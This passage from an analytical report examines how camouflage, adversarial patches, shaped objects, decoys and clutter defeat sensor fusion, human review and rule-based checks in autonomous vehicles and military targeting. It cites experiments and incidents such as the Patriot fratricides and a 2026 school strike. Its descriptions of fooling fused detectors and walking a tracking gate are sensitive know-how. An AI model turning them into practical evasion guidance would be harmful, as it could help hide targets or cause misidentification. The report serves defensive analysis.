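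Now suppose that half of each sensor's failures have one cause in common, such as thick fog or a shape that works against all three. That cause fools every sensor at once 5 percent of the time. In the remaining 95 percent of cases each sensor fails separately with probability $q$, and since the total is still 10 percent,

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10, \qquad q \approx 0.053.$$

The chance of defeating the vote becomes

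$$0.05 + 0.95\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right] \approx 0.058,$$

and the chance of fooling all three is $0.05 + 0.95\,q^3$, or about 5.0 percent. The vote fails twice as often as before, and all three sensors fail together fifty times as often. More sensors would not help much. Even with ten, the common cause would still fool them all 5 percent of the time.

A designer worried about hidden targets might report a target whenever any one sensor detects it. An opponent who wants to hide something then has to fool all three, but a decoy has to fool only one. If a decoy also fools each sensor 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1 percent. Requiring all three sensors to agree has the opposite effect:

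| The system reports a target when | Hidden target escapes, independent failures | Hidden target escapes, half shared | Decoy succeeds, independent failures | Decoy succeeds, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| two of three detect it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| all three detect it | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

No rule in the table is best against both camouflage and decoys. An opponent who knows the rule can choose between them.

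A simple vote can do worse than a single sensor. The vehicle in RAND's scenario can avoid radio interception by keeping its radio off. A two-out-of-three vote then needs both the camera and the radar to detect it, so the vehicle escapes with a probability of $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a camera alone.

A better method weighs each report by how much it changes the odds that a vehicle is present. Suppose vehicles of this kind transmit 30 percent of the time, and the intercept system gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. An intercept then multiplies the odds by 30 (0.30/0.01). Silence multiplies them by only 0.71 (0.70/0.99), so it hardly counts against a clear camera detection. But multiplying the factors from several sensors assumes that their errors are independent, and if one trick fools two sensors, the system counts the same false evidence twice.

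The 10 percent is also only a convenient figure, because an attacker doesn't cause errors at random. An attacker who knows which sensors are in use will look for a cause of error that they share.

### Five camera-radar systems

The most detailed recent test is *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which disturbed the inputs of five published camera-radar systems. It used nuScenes, a public collection of camera, radar and lidar recordings from real drives. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away everything in the picture is. All five merge camera and radar features, but DORN does so at a later stage than the others.

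Zhou and colleagues used eight camera disturbances. Three were ordinary blurs, like those from a dirty lens. Four were motion blurs, which an attacker can cause by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser. The last was the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera. The three radar disturbances gave the radar points false distances, removed points or added ghost points. The team disturbed only one sensor at a time, so the other always supplied good data.

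The table shows the change from each system's normal performance, calculated from its results. For the detection systems, this is the change in mean average precision, a score that falls when a system misses objects or reports false ones. For the others, it is the change in average depth error.

| System | Vertical motion blur, weakest to strongest | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% ghost points added |
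|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection score) | −20% to −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (detection score) | −14% to −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (depth error) | +48% to +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (depth error) | +251% to +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (depth error) | +104% to +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

The camera results list RC-PDA twice, and the table uses the entry with the lower error under normal conditions. The other camera disturbances had similar effects. At their strongest settings, the eight cut detection scores by 21 to 26 percent and raised depth errors by 71 to 417 percent. No radar disturbance cut detection scores by more than 8 percent or raised depth errors by more than 21 percent. Moderate blur was often nearly as harmful as the strongest blur.

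The detection scores may understate the damage, because the team altered only the pictures from the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes cars. Under most of the strong disturbances, both scores level off about a quarter below normal, which would make sense if detection through the front camera had largely failed and the other five cameras still worked.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the systems use them. A camera supplies a dense picture, while the radar in these recordings supplies a few scattered points. The detection systems commonly identify possible objects in the picture first, then keep only the radar points that match one. They also give less weight to low-confidence radar points. Most false radar data therefore never reaches the final answer. The depth systems use the radar's distances more directly, so false distances affect them more.

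The design that protects these systems from bad radar data also keeps good radar data from correcting the camera. If a system can lose 70 percent of its radar points and still detect objects almost as well, the radar was contributing little. Such a system depends mostly on its camera, so calculations that assume independent detectors don't apply to it.

The experiment blurred whole pictures and removed radar points, which are different kinds of damage, so nobody can say that the two were equally severe. Both were also general disturbances. An attacker who calculated the most harmful radar signal might do much more damage, and one who disturbed both sensors together almost certainly would.

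Zhou and colleagues propose that future systems should continuously estimate how reliable each sensor is and rely less on one that seems to have gone wrong. They have not tested this. Disagreement between a camera and a radar shows that something is wrong but not which one to distrust, so they suggest also comparing each sensor's readings with what the system expected from the previous few moments.

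### Attacking the easier sensor

An attacker can do more with a calculated pattern than with blur. In an earlier experiment, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (*Fusion is Not Enough*, 2023) attacked six models that combined a camera with lidar by altering only the camera picture. Attacking the camera is cheap because it can be done with a printed patch, while interfering with lidar takes lasers or specially shaped objects. But the camera looked like the wrong sensor to choose, because models that use lidar alone locate objects much better than models that use cameras alone.

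With a patch on the target, the models' average confidence that it was there fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data still showed it clearly. Other objects in the scene were unaffected. A patch on the road had little effect on four of the six models. It made the other two much worse at detection, cutting the score of one from 0.824 to 0.353 and so hiding cars and pedestrians without patches.

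Fusion gave some protection. The fused models kept 21 percent of their confidence in the target on average, while a comparable model with only cameras kept 10 percent. With the lidar data intact, the fused models should have kept much more. All six models merged data before making a decision, so the patch could spoil the combined result. A separate lidar detector would have found the target as usual. A system that reported a target whenever any one detector found it would therefore have reported this one, but it would also have accepted more decoys.

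The researchers also photographed people on a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and inserted the photographs into 30 frames of recorded data. The patch cut the average confidence for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. Because the lidar data came from the original recordings, the experiment tested a real patch but only partly reproduced the conditions of a moving car. Calculating the patterns also required access to the models.

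### One object against several sensors

The usual argument for fusion assumes that an opponent can't attack every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to disprove this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They changed an object's shape, because stickers don't affect lidar and lasers are hard to use against both sensors together. Dents and bumps alter both the light that reaches the camera and the points that the lidar measures.

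They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to both sensors. A program then moved points on its surface step by step until the fused system no longer detected it. The altered cone looked worn or slightly broken. In simulation, two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, failed to detect the objects more than 90 percent of the time. Objects designed to evade one fusion method also evaded others about 75 percent of the time.

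A 3D-printed version of the altered cone went undetected by a real car's lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both sensors, it went undetected at 85 to 90 percent of the positions tried. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

This contradicts the RAND team's statement, made after Cao and colleagues had published, that such attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. But the attackers knew everything about the system and hid small objects whose shape they could choose freely, whereas a tank's shape is much harder to change. The sensors in RAND's scenario also have less in common than a camera and a lidar, since a vehicle's shape doesn't affect whether an intercept station picks up its radio.

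*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes two later experiments. One, from 2024, used a single object to attack a camera, a lidar and a radar together. The other used a laser to attack lidar and defeated all eight detection programs tested, including some that also used a camera. The laser attack works because a camera measures direction but not distance. False lidar points anywhere along the line from the camera to a real car still agree with the picture, so the camera can't show that they are false.

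Such experiments are still rare. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attacked fused systems, and only four of those attacked several sensors in a coordinated way. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues reject the assumption that fusion is secure simply because it uses more sensors. They also simulated a coordinated attack that made a system detect a pedestrian who wasn't there, but they inserted the false data directly into the recordings and did not build equipment to produce it.

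Most of the evidence comes from recorded drives and simulators, so fusion may look worse in these tests than it would on a battlefield. Fooling two real sensors at the same instant, through dust and at changing angles, is much harder than editing two data files.

### Cross-checking at sea

Combining decisions did better in a maritime experiment reported in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025). The experiment used an uncrewed boat off Plymouth with a camera, a radar and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, size and position. AIS has no protection against false messages, so an attacker can easily report a ship that doesn't exist.

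Each source had its own detector, which gave every contact a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then checked whether other sources had a matching contact, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as the ship's size were consistent. Each check raised or lowered the confidence by a fixed amount. If a false ship starts at 0.7 and each check is worth 0.3, failing all three reduces its confidence to zero.

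The table shows the mean squared error of the confidence, where zero means that the system gave the false contacts no credence at all.

| Attack | Separate detectors | With cross-checks | Best conventional defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (image compression) |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | none tested |
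| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | none tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | none tested |

Cross-checking worked perfectly against a patch or a single false contact, because nothing in the other sources matched it. With three or five false contacts, it reduced the error by only 20 to 29 percent. This doesn't fit Walter and colleagues' statement that extra contacts give the system more information for its checks. Cross-checking probably did worse against several contacts because false AIS and radar contacts close to each other sometimes appeared to confirm one another.

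The altered-pixel attack shows how different sensors can accidentally end up with the same cause of failure. The boat's software combined the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS chart into one image before passing it to the three detectors, so an attacker who could alter that image could create false radar and AIS contacts at the same time. Cross-checks reduced the error by 35 percent. Ordinary image compression reduced it much more, but it can also erase small, distant boats.

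The checks can also cast doubt on real contacts, a problem these attacks did not test because all of them created false ones. A real boat with its AIS switched off and a weak radar echo may appear only in the camera picture, as a patch does. Walter and colleagues mention a stealth ship as one innocent explanation for a missing radar contact. A navy would most want to detect that ship, and a system that lowered its confidence in the contact would help the ship hide. Their system displays a lower score instead of deleting the contact, so an operator can still notice it.

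### The Uber crash

A system that combines several sensors can also fail without an attacker. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and a camera struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from a crossing. Investigators considered the road there adequately lit.

Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the failure from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. The system reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the impact. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. By the time it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera first detected her two seconds before the impact.

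According to the RAND team, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. A case that is unusual for one sensor, such as a person walking beside a bicycle, can be unusual for another too. This is the common cause in the earlier arithmetic, and it can arise without anyone designing it.

The crash is weaker evidence about voting than this suggests, because by RAND's own account the car probably did not combine its sensors' reports. It seems to have used whichever sensor had the latest detection. The worst fault was discarding an object's past positions when its classification changed, which would have been dangerous with any number of sensors. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and the investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

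Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that a fused system should keep a running record of the objects around it and try to match every new detection to one of them, regardless of how the detection is labelled. A truck that a model labels as a truck, then as a building and then as nothing would remain one object moving along a road. Camouflage that only changes the label would then achieve much less, though camouflage that prevented every sensor from detecting the object would still work.

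### Different sensors or different places

Multistatic radar also relies on the difficulty of deceiving several receivers at once, but there the difficulty comes from the receivers' separate and often hidden positions. The sensors on a drone or a car use different physics but sit within a metre or two of each other. They view the target from nearly the same direction, so one carefully shaped side of the target can be enough to deceive them. Their positions are not hidden, and an opponent can study them on a captured drone. Placing different kinds of sensor in different locations would combine both advantages, but it would need data links, which an opponent can jam.

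An added thermal camera is passive, like an ordinary camera, but radar and lidar transmit, so a drone that uses them may reveal itself. Adding radar also brings back the jamming contest that the drone's designers were trying to escape.

Fusion may offer a way out of the contest over machine vision, depending on how a system combines its sensors. Paint and printed patches lose most of their effect if a thermal camera has its own detector and the system acts on that detector's output, but they keep much of it against models that merge features from different sensors, as the camera-only patches showed.

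To counter the stronger design, an opponent needs different materials as well as new paint. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, notes that hiding from visible and infrared cameras at the same time means working with two kinds of physics. Patterns for visible light generally fail in infrared, but *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes newer patches that combine printed patterns with materials that change how the surface appears in infrared. These materials are much easier to obtain than a stealth aircraft was.

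Fusing separate detectors is therefore only a partial way out of the jamming contest, and fusing features often isn't a way out. In either case, decoys become more important. A dummy launcher that has to fool a camera, a thermal camera and a radar needs the right shape, some metal and a heater, which makes it more expensive but not difficult to build. The extra sensors also cost money, and they are lost with a drone that flies only once.

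## Human judgment as a check on machine perception

A striped truck that confuses a recognition model still looks like a truck to a drone pilot. Because people and models make different mistakes, a person can act as another kind of sensor, and an opponent who must deceive both will usually have to spend more. The philosopher David Danks made this argument in IEEE Spectrum. An image-recognition program once mistook a turtle for a rifle, which no intelligence officer would do, so Danks recommends keeping people "in (or on) the loop". A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in.

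Danks also explains that this check can fail because armed forces collect far more pictures and signals than people can look at. Models sort them first, so a person may never see what an attack on the sorting has hidden. Some sensors run a model on board and pass on only what it marks as unusual. If they don't keep the original picture, nobody can check the model's decision later.

### The scenes nobody reviews

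Suppose a model screens 10,000 aerial pictures, 10 of which contain a missile launcher. The model catches 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other pictures. A reviewer then sees 9 launchers and about 100 false alarms. The reviewer never sees the tenth launcher, because it is in one of the 9,891 pictures the model did not flag.

If the reviewer judges 95 percent of the other 109 correctly, about 5 false alarms and 8.6 launchers remain, so the share of real targets rises from one in twelve to almost two in three. That matters a great deal if the next step is an airstrike. But a reviewer who sees only the model's alarms can't add detections, so the chance of finding any given launcher falls slightly, from 90 percent to 85.5.

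An opponent can exploit this arrangement in two ways, by hiding launchers from the model or by overloading the reviewer:

| Situation | Launchers the reviewer sees | False alarms the reviewer sees | Launchers nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 9 | 100 | 1 |
| Camouflage cuts the model's detection rate to 20% | 2 | 100 | 8 |
| Clutter raises the false-alarm rate to 5% | 9 | 500 | 1 |
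| Model set to catch 99%, with 10% false alarms | 9.9 | 999 | 0.1 |

The camouflage shortens the reviewer's queue from 109 scenes to 102. The number of false alarms varies by about ten from day to day by chance, so a drop of seven would not alert the reviewer. The reviewer would also find fewer launchers, but could not tell from that whether the enemy had camouflaged them or moved them.

Clutter makes launchers rarer among the scenes a reviewer checks, and people miss rare items more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching crowded pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. On the normal day in the example, 8 percent of the reviewer's scenes contain a launcher. With the extra clutter,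 fewer than 2 percent do. Making the model more sensitive has a similar drawback, because it hides almost nothing from the reviewer but gives them nine times as many scenes to check.

Random checks of the rejected scenes help more than this suggests. If the reviewer also looks at 500 of them each day and recognises any launcher that appears, the chance of finding at least one of the eight camouflaged launchers is about 34 percent in one day and 87 percent over five. Finding one would reveal that the model has a problem, but the checks would still miss most launchers and add work equal to more than four times the reviewer's normal workload.

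In much of the Ukrainian drone war, a person chooses the target before the model takes over. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, but each pilot can watch only one scene at a time.

### How different the mistakes are

The best-known comparison of people and models in military work comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

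If the two made mistakes independently, both would be wrong about the same object only 6.4 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.16). But snow and haze also make an analyst's work harder, so the true figure is probably higher. The data are also old, and image models have improved much since. Later public trials provide little evidence about recognition. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, software took under ten seconds to propose ways of attacking a target and, by the Air Force's account, made errors about as often as the human staff. But the experiment tested planning, with the target already identified.

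Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), compared people and models in the laboratory on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted images. The best models had caught up with people on most of the tests, but they still tended to get different images wrong. The models' errors were much more similar to one another's. This is a reason for an army to get a second opinion from a person rather than from another model of the same kind.

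However, the separation is incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues calculated adversarial changes that fooled ten image models at once, then showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong one of two labels. A follow-up by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked and changed each pixel by as little as 2 levels out of 255. When asked which of two pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people still chose the one altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance.

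These effects are small compared with those the same methods have on a model, and nobody has used them to hide a tank from an analyst. They matter most for a reviewer working very fast, whose conditions are closer to those of the first experiment.

Ordinary decoys are a much greater threat to human judgment. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, Yugoslav troops in Kosovo set out dummy tanks made of wood and plastic sheeting and imitation guns made of pipes and old wheels. NATO pilots, who mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, bombed some of them. People checked the pictures before and after the strikes. At the end of the war, the Pentagon announced that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO's review later confirmed hits on 93. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that a US Air Force ground team had found 14 wrecked tanks.

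Decoys explain only part of that difference, since pilots sometimes hit the same vehicle twice and the Yugoslav army took damaged tanks home. But the episode shows that a person adds little protection against an object built to look right from a distance. The model and the analyst both look for the shape of a tank, so a dummy tank can fool both, unlike a calculated pattern that exploits something peculiar to the model.

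### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer who would have judged a scene correctly alone may still defer to the model. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using a sample of 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After a first answer, some received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, described as either thoroughly tested or still being tested. They could then change their answers.

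People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to trained crews. It still suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust a system more than they should.

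*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports a harsher test. More than 500 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy dropped from about 70 percent to little more than half. This happened even though they had already committed to an answer, a step often proposed as a protection against automation bias.

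Professional experience helps people resist wrong machine suggestions, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 45 percent.

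The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had already shown the danger in combat. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16's warning equipment reported a hostile radar lock, and its pilot fired at the source, a Patriot radar, without hurting anyone.

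The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nearly everything the Patriot radars tracked was friendly. As in the queue of pictures, even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when real targets are rare.

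Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The operators who killed the Tornado's crew saw a false classification on their screen and had no other evidence to check it against. More vigilance might have made them hesitate, but they could have identified the aircraft only with a working identification signal or a call to headquarters.

Human review can even lower accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, as Maven's analysts were in 2024, and to hurt where the AI was better. An army whose models overtake its analysts may therefore have to accept slightly worse results on ordinary days in exchange for some protection against an attack on the model, though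 none of the experiments measured that protection.

### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 war with Iran made this more urgent. General Caine of the Joint Chiefs announced that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* puts the figure for the first day of the 1991 Gulf War at just over 150. By 5 March the total in Iran had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

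In the war on Iran, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Palantir, an American company, makes the software, which also draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Several years earlier, an Army corps had used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The paper quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, as saying that people would always decide what to shoot, and that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

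A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate isn't the time a person spent on each, because many teams work in parallel and planners choose many fixed targets long before a war. Public sources don't reveal that time.

On that first day, 28 February, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports put the number of dead between 150 and 175, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. An official confirmed this to the Washington Post (2026). The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound, and the targeting record was about nine years old.

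AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people who blamed human error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The government had still published no formal findings when the AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes, including old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

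There is therefore good evidence that the record was out of date, but not that software chose the school. AI may have contributed by speeding up the process so much that people skipped a check, but the warnings CNN describes suggest that commanders could have ordered the check and didn't.

A human reviewer did not necessarily offer protection here. Semafor notes that someone looking at the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Recent satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but the reviewer had to compare them with older ones to see the change. A person and a model working from the same record share its errors, even if they process it differently. Software that compares old and new pictures might have caught the mistake.

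People also misidentify targets when, as far as anyone has reported, no AI is involved. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*. The other aircraft was probably also an F-16, and both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. The investigation is still under way, so it is too early to say whether the decisive error came from a sensor, a data link or a person. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that the US Navy also shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024, while intercepting Houthi missiles.

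### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in force since 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

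Software that recommends targets to a person is neither kind of weapon, so the directive's central rule doesn't settle how carefully the person must check a recommendation from Maven. The word "appropriate" is also vague. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Britain's rules are no more specific and call for "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal.

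The directive is also due to change. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI memorandum that apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Liang, writing in the summer, still treats the requirement as part of the directive, so the memorandum seems to have signalled a change that had not yet been made. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the policy.

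Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline in a letter to the Pentagon. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and warned that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

A Senate committee has proposed firmer rules in its defence bill for 2027. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's testing office would also have to check performance "against adaptive adversaries", a standard that most published defences against adversarial examples have failed. But the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, and the House version of the bill leaves much more to the Pentagon's discretion.

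### When there is time to check

Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that every strike should pass through a fixed point at which a person confirms that the underlying data are current. Oktenli's model is the 2025 B-2 raid on Iran's nuclear sites. Planners had matched weapons to targets years in advance, without time pressure, and the crews carried out those decisions. Oktenli accepts that a few well-studied bunkers are easier to check than a thousand targets, but replies that the school was not hard to find. The process did not require anyone to check whether a nine-year-old record was still accurate.

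Allies have another reason to want such a point. In NATO operations, a national commander can refuse to take part in a strike that would break that nation's rules, a power known as a red card. The red card is useless if the commander has no time to see the target and the evidence.

The usual reply is that war does not allow the time. American air doctrine values tempo because an enemy who is hit faster than it can respond never recovers its balance. Delay also loses mobile targets. If launchers stay in one place for 20 minutes on average, and leave at random, the share that has gone after a review of $t$ minutes is

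$$1 - e^{-t/20}.$$

A one-minute review loses 5 percent of them, and a ten-minute review loses 39 percent. An air-defence crew facing a ballistic missile may have less than a minute in total.

This reply is strong for missiles and launchers but weak for buildings, which the attacker can check before the war starts without slowing the first day. The record of the school, for example, had been out of date for years. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site's record with a recent satellite picture, a thousand sites would take 500 hours, or about one working week for thirteen analysts. The attacker can repeat the check for the sites that matter most.

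How the review works matters as much as how long it takes. Reviewers should have evidence that the model did not use, and they should give their own answer before seeing the model's. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that if the reviewer and the model disagree, the system should hold the strike or pass the case to a third person, because a reviewer asked to reconsider will mostly end up agreeing with the model.

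### Whether deceiving a person takes something new

Human judgment meets the first condition for an exit only against some kinds of deception. Patterns calculated to fool a model lose most of their effect when a person looks at the scene and chooses the target. A person who reviews the model's alarms also stops many false identifications, but can't catch a target that the model never reported. A patch or paint scheme designed to hide a vehicle from the model therefore remains fully effective against this kind of review.

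The second condition, that the opponent needs new equipment to respond, is harder to meet. An opponent who can no longer rely on calculated patterns can go back to nets, dummy tanks and hiding places, which armies already have and which have long deceived people. These take more labour than a printed patch, and a good decoy has to withstand a closer look.

Placing a person ahead of the model is therefore a partial way out of the contest over adversarial patterns, while placing one after it is mostly a safeguard against striking the wrong thing. Either way, the contest shifts towards the reviewer's time and attention, which an opponent can use up with cheap clutter. This is easiest when the other side values striking many targets a day.

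## Checks built from physics and fixed rules

Software can check every detection a model makes, however many there are, which no human reviewer can do. If people write the rules for the check, it has no training data with gaps an attacker could exploit. Engineers can test detections against physical limits, let a simple controller override a complex one, or use a procedure that provably defeats small adversarial patches.

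### Impossible sizes and speeds

An object of height $H$ at range $R$ fills an angle of about $H/R$ in a camera's picture, so the angle and the range together give its height. If a model reports a tank 500 metres away that fills 1.6 milliradians from top to bottom, the object is 80 centimetres high, which is too low for a tank. A rule can reject the report whatever pattern fooled the model. But the range has to come from another instrument, such as a laser rangefinder, and the test fails if the same trick fools both the model and that instrument.

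Speed limits work in a similar way but take longer. If each measured position has a typical error of 3 metres, a speed calculated from two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart has an error of about 127 metres per second, which is too large to check a truck's speed. Over two seconds, the error falls to about 2 metres per second.

A tracking gate compares each new report with a prediction. From a vehicle's earlier movement, the tracker predicts a position $\hat z$. It then calculates how far the reported position $z$ is from that prediction, relative to the usual error:

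$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference, which includes errors in both the prediction and the measurement. If those errors are normally distributed, only 1 percent of genuine reports give a $d^2$ above 6.6, so 6.6 can serve as the threshold. Suppose the tracker predicts a vehicle 15 metres ahead, the model's report puts it 40 metres ahead, and $\sigma$ is 3 metres. Then $d^2$ is $(25/3)^2$, or about 69, and the tracker rejects the report. It would have accepted any distance between 7.3 and 22.7 metres.

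An attacker who knows the rule can stay within it. Moving the reported position 5 metres at a time gives a $d^2$ of only 2.8, and the prediction follows, much as a radar's range gate follows a false echo. The attacker can also blind the sensor first. The tracker's uncertainty grows while no reports arrive, and once $\sigma$ reaches 10 metres, the same 40-metre report gives a $d^2$ of 6.25 and passes. Adding a speed limit slows the gradual attack. If the tracker rejects anything faster than 20 metres per second, the attacker needs at least 1.25 seconds to shift a stationary vehicle's reported position by 25 metres.

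*PerceMon* (2021) applied hand-written rules of this kind to a learned detector in a driving simulator. If the detector was confident about an object away from the edge of the picture, it had to have detected that object in the previous frame too, and the object's boxes in the two frames had to overlap by more than 30 percent. Detectors often lose an object for a frame, so requiring an earlier detection can raise alarms when nobody is attacking. The overlap rule is so loose that a box can move half its length or more between frames and still pass. For an eight-metre truck seen from the side at 30 frames a second, half a length per frame is 120 metres per second.

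Motion tests do better against objects that appear suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compared detected vehicles with the positions expected from earlier lidar scans and reported a 98 percent success rate in detecting false ones.

### Moving like a car

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a program that checks whether an object moves like the thing the detector takes it for. A pattern on the back of a car may lead a detector to label the car as a person, but the box around it is still wide and moves like a car's. PercepGuard works out the type of object from the position and size of the box over at least five frames, and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the detector's.

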